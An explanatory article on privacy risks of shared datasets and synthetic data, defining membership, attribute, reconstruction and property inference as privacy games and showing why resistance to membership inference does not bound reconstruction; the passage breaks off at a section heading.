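# Why resistance to membership inference does not rule out reconstruction of real records from shared datasets

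## What a shared dataset can reveal

Hospitals, statistical offices, banks and technology companies hold detailed records about people. Medical researchers, software developers, firms that train machine-learning models and others want to use these records. A *record* is one row or item of the original data, usually about one person. Sharing the records themselves is slow and legally risky, so the holder often shares something made from them, called a *release*. The privacy question is how much a recipient can learn about the records from the release.

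Researchers who ask for original data can wait months and often fail to get it. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates between 0% and 58% for projects that wanted to pool data from earlier studies. Data holders also have a legal reason to share a substitute. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so its restrictions do not cover a release that the holder can show is anonymous. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), sets out how a holder might show this.

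### Kinds of release

The most familiar kind of shared dataset is the de-identified table. The holder deletes names and identity numbers, then usually alters what remains, for example by blanking out some values or swapping values between rows. Much of the content is still real, so these tables keep the row-level detail that analysts like.

Aggregate statistics, such as the totals, averages and counts that companies and statistical offices publish, contain no individual records but can still reveal one person's data. The EDPB describes a company that publishes its engineers' combined pay, €550,000 a year. Internal reports show that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000. Anyone who sees these reports can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

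Synthetic records are artificial rows. The data holder fits a model, called a generator, to the real table and draws new rows from it, so no synthetic row need correspond to a real person. Health bodies have released many such datasets; Pilgram and colleagues list ones built from US COVID-19 records, English cancer data and Israel's registry of live births. In *Synthetic Data*, a report for the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) also describe more routine uses, such as testing software without repeated legal approvals, or letting several machine-learning teams compete on a problem before one of them works with the real data. They also warn that synthetic data is not automatically private, since a generator can memorise its training rows and reproduce them. Unusual people are the hardest to protect. For example, a synthetic table about wealth will either misrepresent the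 very rich or risk exposing a multi-billionaire.

Image datasets have their own forms of release. A hospital that wants an outside company to train a model on its scans may first encode them, scrambling each image so that a person sees noise but a model can still learn from it. Or the holder may distil the dataset by computing a small set of artificial examples, sometimes a few images per category, that train a model nearly as well as the full collection would. Distilled sets take little storage and computation to use, and they often look nothing like the originals, so they are also attractive as a privacy measure.

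### One table, four questions

Suppose a hospital holds a table of the 1,000 patients it admitted last year. Four invented rows:

| Age | Sex | Postcode district | Days in hospital | Hepatitis C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | F | N4 | 2 | No |
| 71 | M | N7 | 11 | Yes |
| 58 | F | N4 | 5 | No |
| 29 | M | N16 | 1 | No |

The hospital keeps this table and shares a synthetic version of it. The man in the second row is Mr Marsh. An attacker, meaning anyone who holds the release and tries to learn about the original records, could seek four things.

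*Membership inference* means working out whether a candidate record, such as Mr Marsh's, was among the 1,000 in the table. As Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) point out in *SoK*, the attacker already knows what the record contains and learns only that the hospital used it. How much that reveals depends on the table. Here it reveals a hospital stay, but in a table made up only of breast cancer patients, an example from *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), it reveals a diagnosis. Pilgram and colleagues note, and auditors often miss, that most membership tests draw all their candidates from the same population as the table. If the table covers people with HIV, the attacker therefore knows beforehand that every candidate has HIV. Membership then reveals no diagnosis, even though the auditor's report may explain the danger by saying that it would.

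An attacker who knows that Mr Marsh is 71, male and lives in N7, and uses the release to infer whether he has hepatitis C, is carrying out *attribute inference*. The fields the attacker starts with are *quasi-identifiers*, facts that an outsider can plausibly get from public records, voter rolls or social media. Any success needs comparing with a *baseline*, the success the attacker would have had without the release. If 40 of the 1,000 patients have hepatitis C, someone who always guesses "no" is right 96% of the time without learning anything. A correct "yes" for Mr Marsh is more interesting, though it may come from a general pattern among older men with long stays rather than from his own row.

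*Reconstruction* means recovering all or part of a real record's content from the release, such as the row "71, M, N7, 11 days, yes", to some stated accuracy. The attack may be *targeted*, aimed at one record chosen in advance, or *untargeted*, aimed at recovering any real rows. Reconstruction overlaps with attribute inference, since an attacker who fills in every unknown field has completed the row. Golob and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction is still useful because some reconstruction attacks begin with no knowledge of the person.

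*Property inference* means learning a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as that the share of patients with hepatitis C was nearer 12% than 4%. The figure concerns no patient in particular, but the hospital may have good reasons to keep it private, and so may the people of N7. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives a commercial example, in which someone studying a malware detector might learn which testing environment produced its training data.

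### From a row to a name

None of this gives the attacker a name. If the attacker reconstructs the second row exactly, it describes a 71-year-old man from N7 who spent eleven days in hospital. Connecting that row to Mr Marsh is called *re-identification*, and it requires an outside source, such as a voter roll or a neighbour's memory. If three 71-year-old men live in N7 and nobody remembers which of them was away for eleven days, the attacker has a real patient's row but can't tell whose it is.

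The EDPB makes a similar distinction. A release fails its "No Record Isolation" criterion if it contains a combination of values unique to one individual. The holder must then check whether someone could use the isolated record to single that individual out. Legally, a person is identifiable, even without being named, if others can distinguish him and treat him differently using means they are reasonably likely to use.

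*Anonymize or synthesize?*, a study of heart failure data, observes that anonymisation and synthesis typically provide explicit protection only against re-identification. Synthetic rows usually don't correspond to real patients who could be identified, but attackers can still use them for attribute and membership inference.

### How auditors score a membership test

A membership attack scores each candidate record, with a higher score meaning the record is more likely to be a member. The simplest version bases the score on how close the candidate is to the nearest synthetic row. *PEARL* (2026), a framework for evaluating synthetic educational data, uses this method for screening and cautions that passing the screen does not prove the data is safe from all attacks.

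Stronger attacks rely on shadow modelling, which *ReMIA* (2026) describes as the state of the art against synthetic data generators. The attacker trains the same kind of generator many times on similar data, including the target record in only some runs, and then trains a classifier to tell from the output whether the record was included. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such an attack can detect. In its US census data, only one record had "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. Generators trained on that record produced the value in 92% of cases, and generators trained without it never did. The synthetic rows with that value were not the closest ones to the target, so tests based on distance passed the release as private.

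Once every candidate has a score, the auditor picks a threshold and labels the candidates who score above it as members. If the attack labels 60 of 100 members and 40 of 100 non-members as members, its true-positive rate (TPR) is 0.6 and its false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.4. The difference, 0.2, is the *membership advantage*, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. To avoid depending on one threshold, auditors often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

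Both numbers are averages, so they can hide an attack that reveals the membership of a few people with certainty. For example, an attack might identify five of the 100 members with complete confidence and do no better than guessing on everyone else. Its advantage would be 0.05 and its AUC 0.525, barely above chance. Auditors therefore now also report the TPR at a very low FPR, which is the share of members the attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. In the example, that figure is 5% at an FPR of zero. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) credit Nicholas Carlini and co-workers with making this the standard measure for the most exposed records.

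Auditors commonly average a record's risk across many datasets that might have contained it. This can also mislead, because the holder will release something made from only one dataset. Guépin and colleagues instead measured risk in the actual dataset. They found that for Synthpop, a popular generator, the common method had rated 94% of the high-risk records as low-risk. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that detectability varies widely from person to person, and concludes that an audit should be based on the most detectable target.

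### Differential privacy

Membership scores describe how particular attacks performed, whereas *differential privacy* limits every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The core idea, as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, is that the release should come out roughly the same whether or not any one person's data went in. The data holder achieves this by adding a measured amount of randomness to the procedure that makes the release.

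Formally, let M be that procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far the probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often zero. The guarantee is a property of the procedure that produces a table, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the released table.

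The definition implies a limit on any membership attack, which *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) gives as TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 10 and the same false-positive rate, the bound exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. Pilgram and colleagues found ε values from 0.1 to above 18 in government and industry deployments. Because the definition compares datasets that differ in one record, it is not meant to hide facts that one record barely affects, such as the share of patients with hepatitis C.

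### Why membership became the standard audit

Membership inference began outside machine learning. In 2008, Nils Homer and co-workers showed that published summaries of genetic data could reveal whether a given person's DNA was included. Reza Shokri and co-workers applied the idea to trained models in 2017, and Golob and colleagues now describe it as the "de facto privacy audit" for synthetic data. The systematic review *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data* found 19 studies that assessed privacy, 58% of which focused on membership.

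Membership inference is appealing as an audit partly because the attacker has to get only one bit right, member or non-member, as *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) notes. The auditor knows the true answer and never has to decide how close a guess must be to count. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) adds that rebuilding a record may be too hard a task to expose small leaks, which a yes-or-no question can still detect. The nearest-neighbour version of the audit can also run with little computation, whereas for the strong version Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow generators for each record they attacked and another 1,000 to evaluate the result. Membership inference also comes closer than the other usual attacks to being the exact opposite of what differential privacy guarantees, according to *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025).

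The remaining reason, which matters most when a holder defends a release, is that many researchers regard membership inference as a limit on all other attacks. Yao and colleagues call it an "upper bound on more severe threats such as reconstruction or attribute inference", and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) also treats it as a bound on the success of other attacks. If they are right, a release that passes a membership inference test needs no separate check for reconstruction. Even some critics of the test worry that it overstates the risk rather than understates it. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that membership attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on them leads holders to damage useful models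 with needless protection.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) sets out an argument that resistance to membership inference rules out accurate reconstruction. If an attacker can accurately reconstruct a missing record, they can also tell which of two candidates was in the data, by reconstructing the record and picking the candidate it resembles more. So if membership inference is impossible, accurate reconstruction must be impossible too.

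*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) makes a parallel argument for attribute inference. A membership test can hide one field of a candidate record, have the attribute attacker guess it, and label the record a member if the guess is right. The test's advantage equals the attribute attacker's advantage when that attacker is scored by the gap between its success rates on members and non-members. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) questions the general view that grew out of such results, because an attacker can learn a sensitive value from the release even if it succeeds equally often on members and non-members.

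The reconstruction argument assumes an *informed* attacker, who knows every record in the original data except the target and has to choose between two candidates for the last place. This task is called *strong membership inference*. The attacker in an ordinary audit has much less information, typically the release, one candidate record and some similar data from elsewhere. When data holders cite a low score as a limit on all other attacks, it usually comes from this weaker test.

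## How privacy games define each attack

Two auditors can both report a result for "membership inference" after testing attackers with very different knowledge. Researchers make such differences explicit by writing each attack as a *privacy game*, a step-by-step experiment with two players, an idea borrowed from cryptography. Salem and colleagues collected the games published by August 2022 and found that, for membership inference alone, small differences between versions could substantially change the results. They rewrote the main games in one notation, which the definitions below follow. Their attacker receives a trained model. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) defines the membership game for an attacker who receives a synthetic dataset instead, and the other games can be adapted to dataset releases in the same way.

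### Players, secrets and baselines

One player, the *challenger*, represents the data holder. The challenger assembles the original data, usually by drawing n records at random from a source population, and produces the release from it. The challenger also has a secret, such as the result of a coin toss that decided whether a particular record was included in the data. The other player, the *attacker*, receives the release and some background knowledge and tries to guess the secret. The attacker's success rate is the probability of a correct guess over all the random choices in the game.

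The attacker's background knowledge in these games includes the procedure that made the release. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* explains that relying on a secret method is generally bad practice in security. Most games also put no limit on the attacker's computing power.

A success rate means little until someone compares it with the baseline, G. The *advantage* does this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over the baseline the attacker achieved:

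advantage = (success rate − G) / (1 − G).

For hepatitis C in the hospital table, always guessing "no" gives G = 0.96. Suppose an attack identifies ten of the 40 infected patients and flags no uninfected ones. It is right 97% of the time, and its advantage is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25.

When the secret is a fair coin toss, G is 1/2 and the formula becomes 2 × success rate − 1. This equals the membership advantage that auditors compute by subtracting the false positive rate (FPR) from the true positive rate (TPR). Half the candidates are members, so the success rate is ½ TPR + ½ (1 − FPR), and doubling that and subtracting one gives TPR − FPR.

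Golob and colleagues build the baseline into the score differently, by giving more credit for rare values. A correct answer earns n divided by the number of records that share the value. In the hospital example, each correct "yes" earns 25 points and each correct "no" about 1.04. Always guessing "no" then scores 50% of the available points instead of 96%, and the attack that finds ten infected patients scores 62.5%. For a field with C possible values, always guessing the most common one scores 100/C percent, however unevenly the values are distributed.

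The baseline is hard to set if nobody knows what the attacker knew beforehand. A game's designer can often avoid this problem by making the attacker choose between two equally likely values, or by randomising the sensitive field before computing the release, as Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) do for published statistics in *DeSIA*.

### Games about who is in the data

The ordinary membership inference game runs as follows:

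1. The challenger draws n records from the source population to form the original data.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a candidate at random from the original data. On tails, the candidate is a fresh draw from the population.
3. The challenger makes the release from the original data and gives the attacker both the release and the candidate.
4. The attacker, who also knows n and how common each kind of record is in the population, guesses how the coin landed.

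The fair coin is unrealistic, since most people an attacker might ask about were probably never in the data. But Salem and colleagues note that for a secret with two possible values, the advantage at any other odds is no greater than at even odds. If one person contributes several records, such as repeated hospital visits, another version of the game tests for all of them together.

On tails, the fresh draw may match a record already in the data. Some published games exclude such matches, which can give the attacker an advantage unrelated to the release. Suppose half the population share one identical record. Any sizeable dataset will contain that record, so the challenger will never offer it as a non-member. An attacker who says "member" whenever that record comes up, and "non-member" otherwise, correctly identifies half the members with no false positives, which is an advantage of 0.5 without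 looking at the release.

In *strong membership inference*, the attacker knows the other n − 1 records and two candidates for the last one. The candidates might be Mr Marsh's real row and the same row with his hepatitis C status changed to "no". The challenger picks one by coin toss, adds it to the data, makes the release, and asks the attacker which candidate was used. If the release procedure is not random, the attacker can run it on both versions of the data and see which output matches the release. A hospital that publishes an exact count of infected patients therefore loses this game every time, even though an ordinary attacker would learn very little about Mr Marsh from the count alone.

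The *differential-privacy distinguishing* game has the same steps, but the attacker chooses the n − 1 records and both candidates. The attacker can pick the combination that the procedure protects worst, for example a billionaire and a pauper as candidates for a table of people on average incomes. This corresponds to the definition of differential privacy, which covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record. If the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, no attacker's advantage can exceed

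(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

a limit that Salem and colleagues credit to Humphries and co-workers. With δ = 0, the limit is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1. For ε = 10 it is above 0.999, which is almost no protection in this game.

### Games about what the records contain

The *attribute inference* game starts like ordinary membership inference. The challenger draws the data, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a target from the data or the population. But the attacker sees only part of the target's record, such as age, sex and postcode, and has to infer the rest, which may be one field or, in Golob and colleagues' version, every field that is not a quasi-identifier. That version has no coin toss because all the targets come from the original data.

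The coin toss makes the attacker's success on people outside the data the baseline for the attribute game. The choice of baseline can decide whether an attack looks serious. Suppose an attacker correctly infers a yes-or-no field for 70% of people in the data and 68% of people outside it, while someone without the release would be right 50% of the time. The gap between members and outsiders is only 0.02, but the attacker's advantage over having no release is 0.4. In a related game, often called *model inversion*, the challenger draws all targets from the population, so the game measures what the release reveals about people in general. Salem and colleagues say it is debatable whether that should count as a privacy risk, since the attacker may be learning about people whose data the holder never had.

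Balle, Cherubin and Hayes defined the main game for *targeted reconstruction*, which has an informed attacker:

1. The challenger takes a fixed set of n − 1 records, which the attacker also knows.
2. The challenger draws the target record from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the attacker already believes about it.
3. The challenger adds the target to the other records and makes the release.
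4. The attacker produces a record, and wins if it is close enough to the target.

Balle and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every record but one, such as 999 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Hardly anyone knows that much, but they chose this attacker because a defence that works against someone with that knowledge also works against anyone who knows less. Reconstruction is harder than strong membership inference because the attacker is not given two candidates to choose from. If the prior contains just two equally likely records and the attacker must name the right one exactly, the two games are the same.

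Targeted attacks do not require an informed attacker. Researchers have tested language models by planting a made-up secret in the training text, such as a sentence with a random four-digit PIN, and measuring how much access to the model narrows down the possible PINs.

In *untargeted reconstruction*, the challenger draws the original data and makes the release, and there is no target. The attacker lists records and is scored on the share that are in the original data. Salem and colleagues consider this more realistic than the informed game, but it has no built-in baseline for matches that occur by chance. The synthetic table in *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) had no exact copies of its 9,000 training records, but nine of its rows matched real records that the researchers had kept out of the generation process. An attacker who listed those rows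 would have described nine real people without recovering anything from the training data. Narcissus resiliency, a more recent definition, addresses chance matches.

### The property inference game

For *property inference*, the challenger starts with two versions of the source population. In one, 4% of patients have hepatitis C, and in the other 12% do. The challenger tosses a coin to pick a version, draws the whole dataset from it and makes the release. The attacker knows both versions and must guess which one the data came from. The target is a property of the population rather than any individual record. The coin toss changes the source of every row, whereas in the membership games it affects at most one row.

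| Game | What the attacker knows besides the release and the procedure | Secret | How the attacker wins | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership inference | The population's distribution, n, one candidate | Whether the candidate came from the original data | Guesses the coin toss | 1/2 |
| Strong membership inference | All other records, two candidates | Which candidate completes the data | Names the right candidate | 1/2 |
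| Differential-privacy distinguishing | The same, after choosing all of these records | Which candidate completes the data | Names the right candidate | 1/2 |
| Attribute inference | The population's distribution, n, part of the target's record | The rest of the record | Fills it in correctly | Success on people outside the data, or the best guess without the release |
| Targeted reconstruction, informed attacker | All other records, a prior for the target | The target record | Produces a record within the permitted error | Best guess without the release |
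| Untargeted reconstruction | The population's distribution, n | The original records | Lists records that are in the data, scored by the share that are right | None built in; chance matches need a separate estimate |
| Property inference | Two possible source populations | Which population the data came from | Names the right population | 1/2 |

### Reconstruction robustness

A reconstruction game needs a rule for how close is close enough. Balle and colleagues measure the difference between the real record and the attacker's version with an error function ℓ, and use two numbers to describe the protection. Let M be the procedure, D₋ the other n − 1 records, and Z a target drawn from the prior π. M is *(η, γ)-reconstruction robust* for that prior and error function if, for every possible D₋ and every attack A,

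Pr[ℓ(Z, A(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The number η (eta) is the largest error that still counts as a successful reconstruction, and γ (gamma) is the highest success probability any attacker can achieve. Good protection means a large η with a small γ, so that even a rough reconstruction is unlikely. For a given procedure, raising η also tends to raise γ, because a looser standard of success is easier to meet.

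Neither number means much on its own. Suppose an attacker wants to know how long Mr Marsh was in hospital and believes that every stay from 1 to 20 days is equally likely. If only the exact number counts as a success, guessing without the release works 5% of the time. If a guess within three days also counts, guessing 10 days covers every stay from 7 to 13 days and works 35% of the time. Balle and colleagues use κ (kappa) for this baseline, the success rate of the best attack that ignores the release. Since any attacker can ignore the release, γ cannot be lower than κ.

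With η = 3 days and γ = 0.35, the release does not help this attacker. If the attacker had considered every stay from 1 to 100 days equally likely, κ would be 7%, and the same η and γ would allow a fivefold improvement. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that, in general, η and γ may not be informative in isolation because they depend heavily on the data distribution and the error function.

The choice of error function is partly a policy question. An attacker who reconstructs a photograph of a car with a readable licence plate has done serious harm even if the rest of the picture is wrong. Averaging the error over all pixels could give that reconstruction a worse score than one with a perfect background and an illegible plate. Balle and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the smallest leak that would significantly harm the person concerned.

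When only an exact match counts, Salem and colleagues define the reconstruction advantage as the attacker's success rate minus that of a random draw from the population. They don't divide by 1 − G, as the general formula does, but this makes little difference when a random draw is very unlikely to match exactly.

### Average, individual and worst cases

Each game's result also depends on who chooses the target. If the challenger picks it at random, as in ordinary membership inference, the result is an average over people and a poor measure of the risk to outliers. If the target is fixed in advance, as in strong membership inference, the result describes the risk to that individual. Such a game could measure how exposed Mr Marsh is, given the other 999 patients. If the attacker chooses the target, the result is a worst case that covers everyone.

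Privacy games also differ in who chooses the rest of the data. In one published version of the membership game, the attacker picks the candidate but the challenger draws the other records at random. A good result in this game applies to even the most unusual person, but only in a typical dataset. In the differential-privacy game, the attacker chooses everything, so a good result also covers unusual people in unusual datasets. Guépin and colleagues objected to the usual audit's choice of datasets.

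Reconstruction robustness holds for every possible set of other records, but it averages over targets drawn from the prior. A procedure with γ = 0.01 might give every possible target a 1% chance of exposure, or it might expose one kind of record every time, provided that the prior gives such records a total probability of at most 1%. The difference matters to a data holder worried about patients with rare diseases, because their records could be the kind that is always exposed.

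### Membership privacy and low attack scores

*Membership privacy* (Ninghui Li and co-workers, 2013) formally defines the term "membership privacy", which a holder may want to use for a release that has done well in a membership test. In this definition, an attacker starts with some probability that a person is in the data and updates it after seeing the release. *Positive* membership privacy limits how much more confident the attacker can become that the person is in the data, and *negative* membership privacy limits how much more confident the attacker can become that the person is not.

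Tramèr, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Differential Privacy with Bounded Priors*, restate the positive version as two inequalities. With λ (lambda) for the permitted factor, which must be at least 1, they are

Pr[in the data | release] ≤ λ × Pr[in the data]

Pr[not in the data | release] ≥ Pr[not in the data] / λ.

Li (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Classifiers*, works through the case λ = 1.25. An attacker who starts 20% sure that someone is in the data can end up at most 25% sure. For an attacker who starts 80% sure, the first inequality would allow complete certainty (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The second inequality keeps the probability that the person is absent at or above 0.2/1.25 = 16%, so the attacker can be at most 84% sure.

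Li argues for protecting membership in particular because known privacy failures involved someone learning that a person was in a dataset. For example, researchers showed that six to eight approximate film ratings, with dates, were usually enough to pick out one subscriber's record in the data that Netflix released in 2006. Attaching a name to a record reveals that the person is in the data, so a release that hides membership also prevents re-identification.

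No useful release can satisfy the definition for every possible starting belief, because it would have to look almost the same for two completely different datasets. The holder must therefore state which family of beliefs the guarantee covers. If the family contains the beliefs of attackers who know the dataset's size and otherwise treat each person's presence as independent of everyone else's, the guarantee is equivalent to differential privacy with λ = e^ε and δ = 0. A narrower family permits less noise. For λ = 2, Tramèr and colleagues calculate that the full family above requires ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), but ε = ln 3 (about 1.10) is enough if the attacker starts by giving each uncertain person exactly a 50% chance of being in the dataset. When they applied the idea to published results from genetic studies, they could reach an acceptable balance of privacy and accuracy with up to 2,500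 fewer patients.

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) similarly weakens the attacker. Its "practical membership privacy" assumes an attacker who knows the data distribution but isn't certain of any record in the dataset.

These definitions cover every attack available to the kind of attacker they describe, while an audit score covers only the attacks tested. In *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, the researchers tested their release on 993 members and 993 non-members, and the attack they selected had an average AUC of 0.4984 and a membership advantage of 0.0079. The same evaluation gave an AUC of 1 on a plain copy of the data, which shows that the test could detect membership. The researchers still state that their result applies to the releases, candidates and attacks they considered and is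 not a formal privacy guarantee. The advantage of 0.0079 is not an upper bound, and the best possible attack might do much better.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, think that researchers too often skip even this much. They screened papers from three major machine-learning conferences, including ICML, in 2024 and 2025. Only a small minority of the 2025 ICML papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or a test against attackers. The other privacy claims rested on the data being synthetic. In their view, "private" should always be a claim about what a specified attacker can infer, so that others can try to disprove it.

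Li is more hopeful about scores. He argues that nobody can prove an ordinary classifier is private, but that resistance to the best membership attacks would be good evidence of privacy if researchers understood those attacks well enough. People trust standard ciphers on much the same basis. Li leaves open how close researchers are to that understanding for classifiers. It seems some way off for synthetic data, because Yao and colleagues exposed records in releases that had passed distance-based tests.

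### Reductions between games

To argue that protection in one game gives protection in another, researchers use a *reduction*, which turns an attacker for one game into an attacker for the other. In Salem and colleagues' definition, game X reduces to game Y if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every attacker A in game Y, there is an attacker B in game X with

advantage of B in X ≥ c × advantage of A in Y.

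Usually B runs A and uses its answer. The earlier membership test built on an attribute attacker is an example, with c = 1 because the two have equal advantages. Golob and colleagues also use a reduction in practice, turning their reconstruction attacks into membership attacks to compare both on one scale.

A reduction turns any attack in Y into an attack in X, so protection in X implies protection in Y. If no attacker in X has an advantage above p, no attacker in Y can have one above p/c, because otherwise B would have an advantage above p in X. In the example, a procedure that limits every membership attacker to an advantage of 0.01 also limits every attribute attacker to 0.01, with the attribute advantage measured against people outside the data.

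The usefulness of a reduction also depends on the size of c. There is a reduction in the opposite direction, from attribute inference to membership inference, with c = 1/m, where m is the number of values the hidden field can take. If every attribute attacker has an advantage of at most 0.01, the limit on a membership attacker's advantage is 0.02 for a yes-or-no field. For a field with 100 possible diagnoses, the limit is 1, which doesn't restrict membership attackers.

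The limit p must hold for every attacker in game X, so a data holder can't substitute a low audit score for it. Salem and colleagues note that proofs of such limits are rare and that the main ones are for differentially private procedures.

One procedure that protects well in one game but fails badly in another is enough to show that no reduction exists from the first to the second. Salem and colleagues found a procedure that protects well against ordinary membership inference but fails badly against reconstruction by an informed attacker.

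## Why a low membership score does not bound reconstruction

Suppose a hospital records whether each of 10,000 patients has blood pressure above the population median, and publishes only the exact number who do. Each record is a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the two values are equally likely. Salem and colleagues write their proof for the exact count of n such bits.

### Attacking an exact count

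In the membership game, the last record in the dataset is either the candidate or a fresh draw from the population, and the attacker must say which. Salem and colleagues show the attacker both records. Any limit on this better-informed attacker also applies to the ordinary one, who sees only the candidate.

Half the time the two records hold the same bit, so nobody could tell which one went in. When the bits differ, the attacker has to work out from the total which one was added to the other 9,999. The best rule is to answer 1 if the total is above 5,000 and 0 if it isn't. This rule is nearly useless because the last bit affects the answer only when the others add up to exactly 5,000, which happens about 0.8% of the time. If they add up to more than that, the answer is 1 whichever record went in, and if they add up to less, it is 0.

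The advantage is therefore about 0.008 when the records differ and 0 when they match, for an average of 0.004. With more patients, any exact total becomes less likely, and the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Salem and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit of 1/√n on any membership attacker's advantage, which is 0.01 for 10,000 patients and 0.001 for a million.

The informed attacker in the reconstruction game knows the other 9,999 bits and can subtract their sum from the published total to get Mr Marsh's bit. This method is always right, while a guess would be right half the time. It works just as well with a million patients, so the hospital can push the membership advantage as close to zero as it likes by adding patients, without making reconstruction any harder.

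### What the proof does not show

Each record in the proof is one bit, so reconstructing it means determining whether that bit is 0 or 1. The proof does not involve reconstructing an entire row such as "71, M, N7, 11 days, yes".

The two attackers also have very different information, and Salem and colleagues trace the result to this difference. The reconstruction attacker knows 9,999 of the bits and the membership attacker knows none. When both attackers have the same knowledge, the count resists both attacks or neither. If the membership attacker also knew the 9,999 bits, the same subtraction would win the membership game whenever the candidate and the fresh draw hold different bits. If the reconstruction attacker did not know them, the best strategy would be to guess Mr Marsh's bit from the total alone, which is right about 50.4% of the time.

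The subtraction needs only the total for the other 9,999 patients, so the attacker doesn't have to know their individual blood pressure readings. Suppose the hospital publishes the count for those patients on Monday and an updated count on Tuesday, after Mr Marsh joins the register. Anyone who kept Monday's figure can recover his bit, although each count on its own would pass an ordinary membership test. In the EDPB's example of the six engineers, the attacker learns a whole salary in the same way.

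### Giving both attackers the same knowledge

Salem and colleagues also prove that reconstruction and membership inference are linked when the membership inference is strong rather than ordinary. In their Theorem 13, the other n − 1 records are fixed, and the last record is equally likely to be either of two candidates, z₀ and z₁. If a reconstruction attacker can produce a record within error η of the true one with probability γ, where η is less than half the distance between the candidates, then some strong membership attacker has an advantage of at least 2γ − 1.

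In the proof, the membership attacker uses the strategy described earlier of reconstructing the record and naming the candidate closer to the reconstruction. Suppose the two candidates differ only in the length of a hospital stay, which is 3 days for one and 11 for the other. The stays are 8 days apart, so a reconstruction within 3 days of the truth is always closer to the true candidate. The attacker is therefore right whenever the reconstruction succeeds, so it is right with probability at least γ and has an advantage of at least 2γ − 1.

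A data holder would use the theorem in the other direction. If no strong membership attacker has an advantage above p, then 2γ − 1 cannot exceed p, and so

γ ≤ (1 + p) / 2.

With p = 0.01, an attacker choosing between two candidates succeeds at most 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For the exact count, p is 1 and the formula guarantees no protection.

The theorem requires an error function that behaves like a distance. The error from z₀ to z₁ must equal the error from z₁ to z₀, and it must never exceed the sum of the errors from z₀ to a third record and from that record to z₁. Mean squared error, one of the measures that *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* uses for images, violates the second condition, but its square root satisfies it. An auditor who scores reconstructions by squared error therefore has to convert the threshold before applying the theorem.

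### More than two candidates

Real attackers seldom start with just two candidate records. Salem and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers attackers with any prior by comparing reconstruction with the differential-privacy distinguishing game, in which the attacker chooses both candidates and the other records.

The distinguishing attacker draws two records at random from the prior and submits them as the candidates. If they are more than 2η apart, the attacker runs the reconstruction and names the nearer one. If they are closer than that, the attacker tosses a coin. Let α be the probability that the second draw lands more than 2η from the first, taking the least favourable first draw. The attacker is then right with probability at least αγ + (1 − α)/2, and has an advantage of at least

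2α(γ − 1/2).

If every distinguishing attacker's advantage is at most p, then γ ≤ 1/2 + p/(2α). With p = 0.01 and α = 0.9, the attacker can reconstruct the record at most 50.6% of the time.

That result is good when guessing would succeed half the time, but poor otherwise. Suppose the prior covers a million equally likely and very different rows, so that a guess is right once in a million times. The theorem would still allow a release from which the attacker rebuilds the row 49% of the time. When γ is below one half, the formula gives a negative lower bound on the best attacker's advantage, which is always at least zero, so Theorem 3 is stated only for γ of at least one half.

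The gap comes from the rule that the distinguishing attacker follows. Even when the reconstruction has failed and resembles neither candidate, the attacker names the nearer one, and the proof has to allow for that answer being wrong every time. A more cautious rule avoids the problem. The attacker names a candidate only if the reconstruction falls within η of that candidate and not of the other, and tosses a coin in all other cases. The candidate that the challenger left out had no influence on the release, so the reconstruction falls within η of it no more often than the baseline κ, the success rate of the best guess without the release. The advantage is then at least γ − κ, which means that

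γ ≤ κ + p.

With a baseline of one in a million and p = 0.01, the attacker can rebuild the row at most about 1% of the time. So a proven limit on the distinguishing game, with a small enough p, protects any record the attacker picks in advance, even when reconstruction is rare.

### Ten published records

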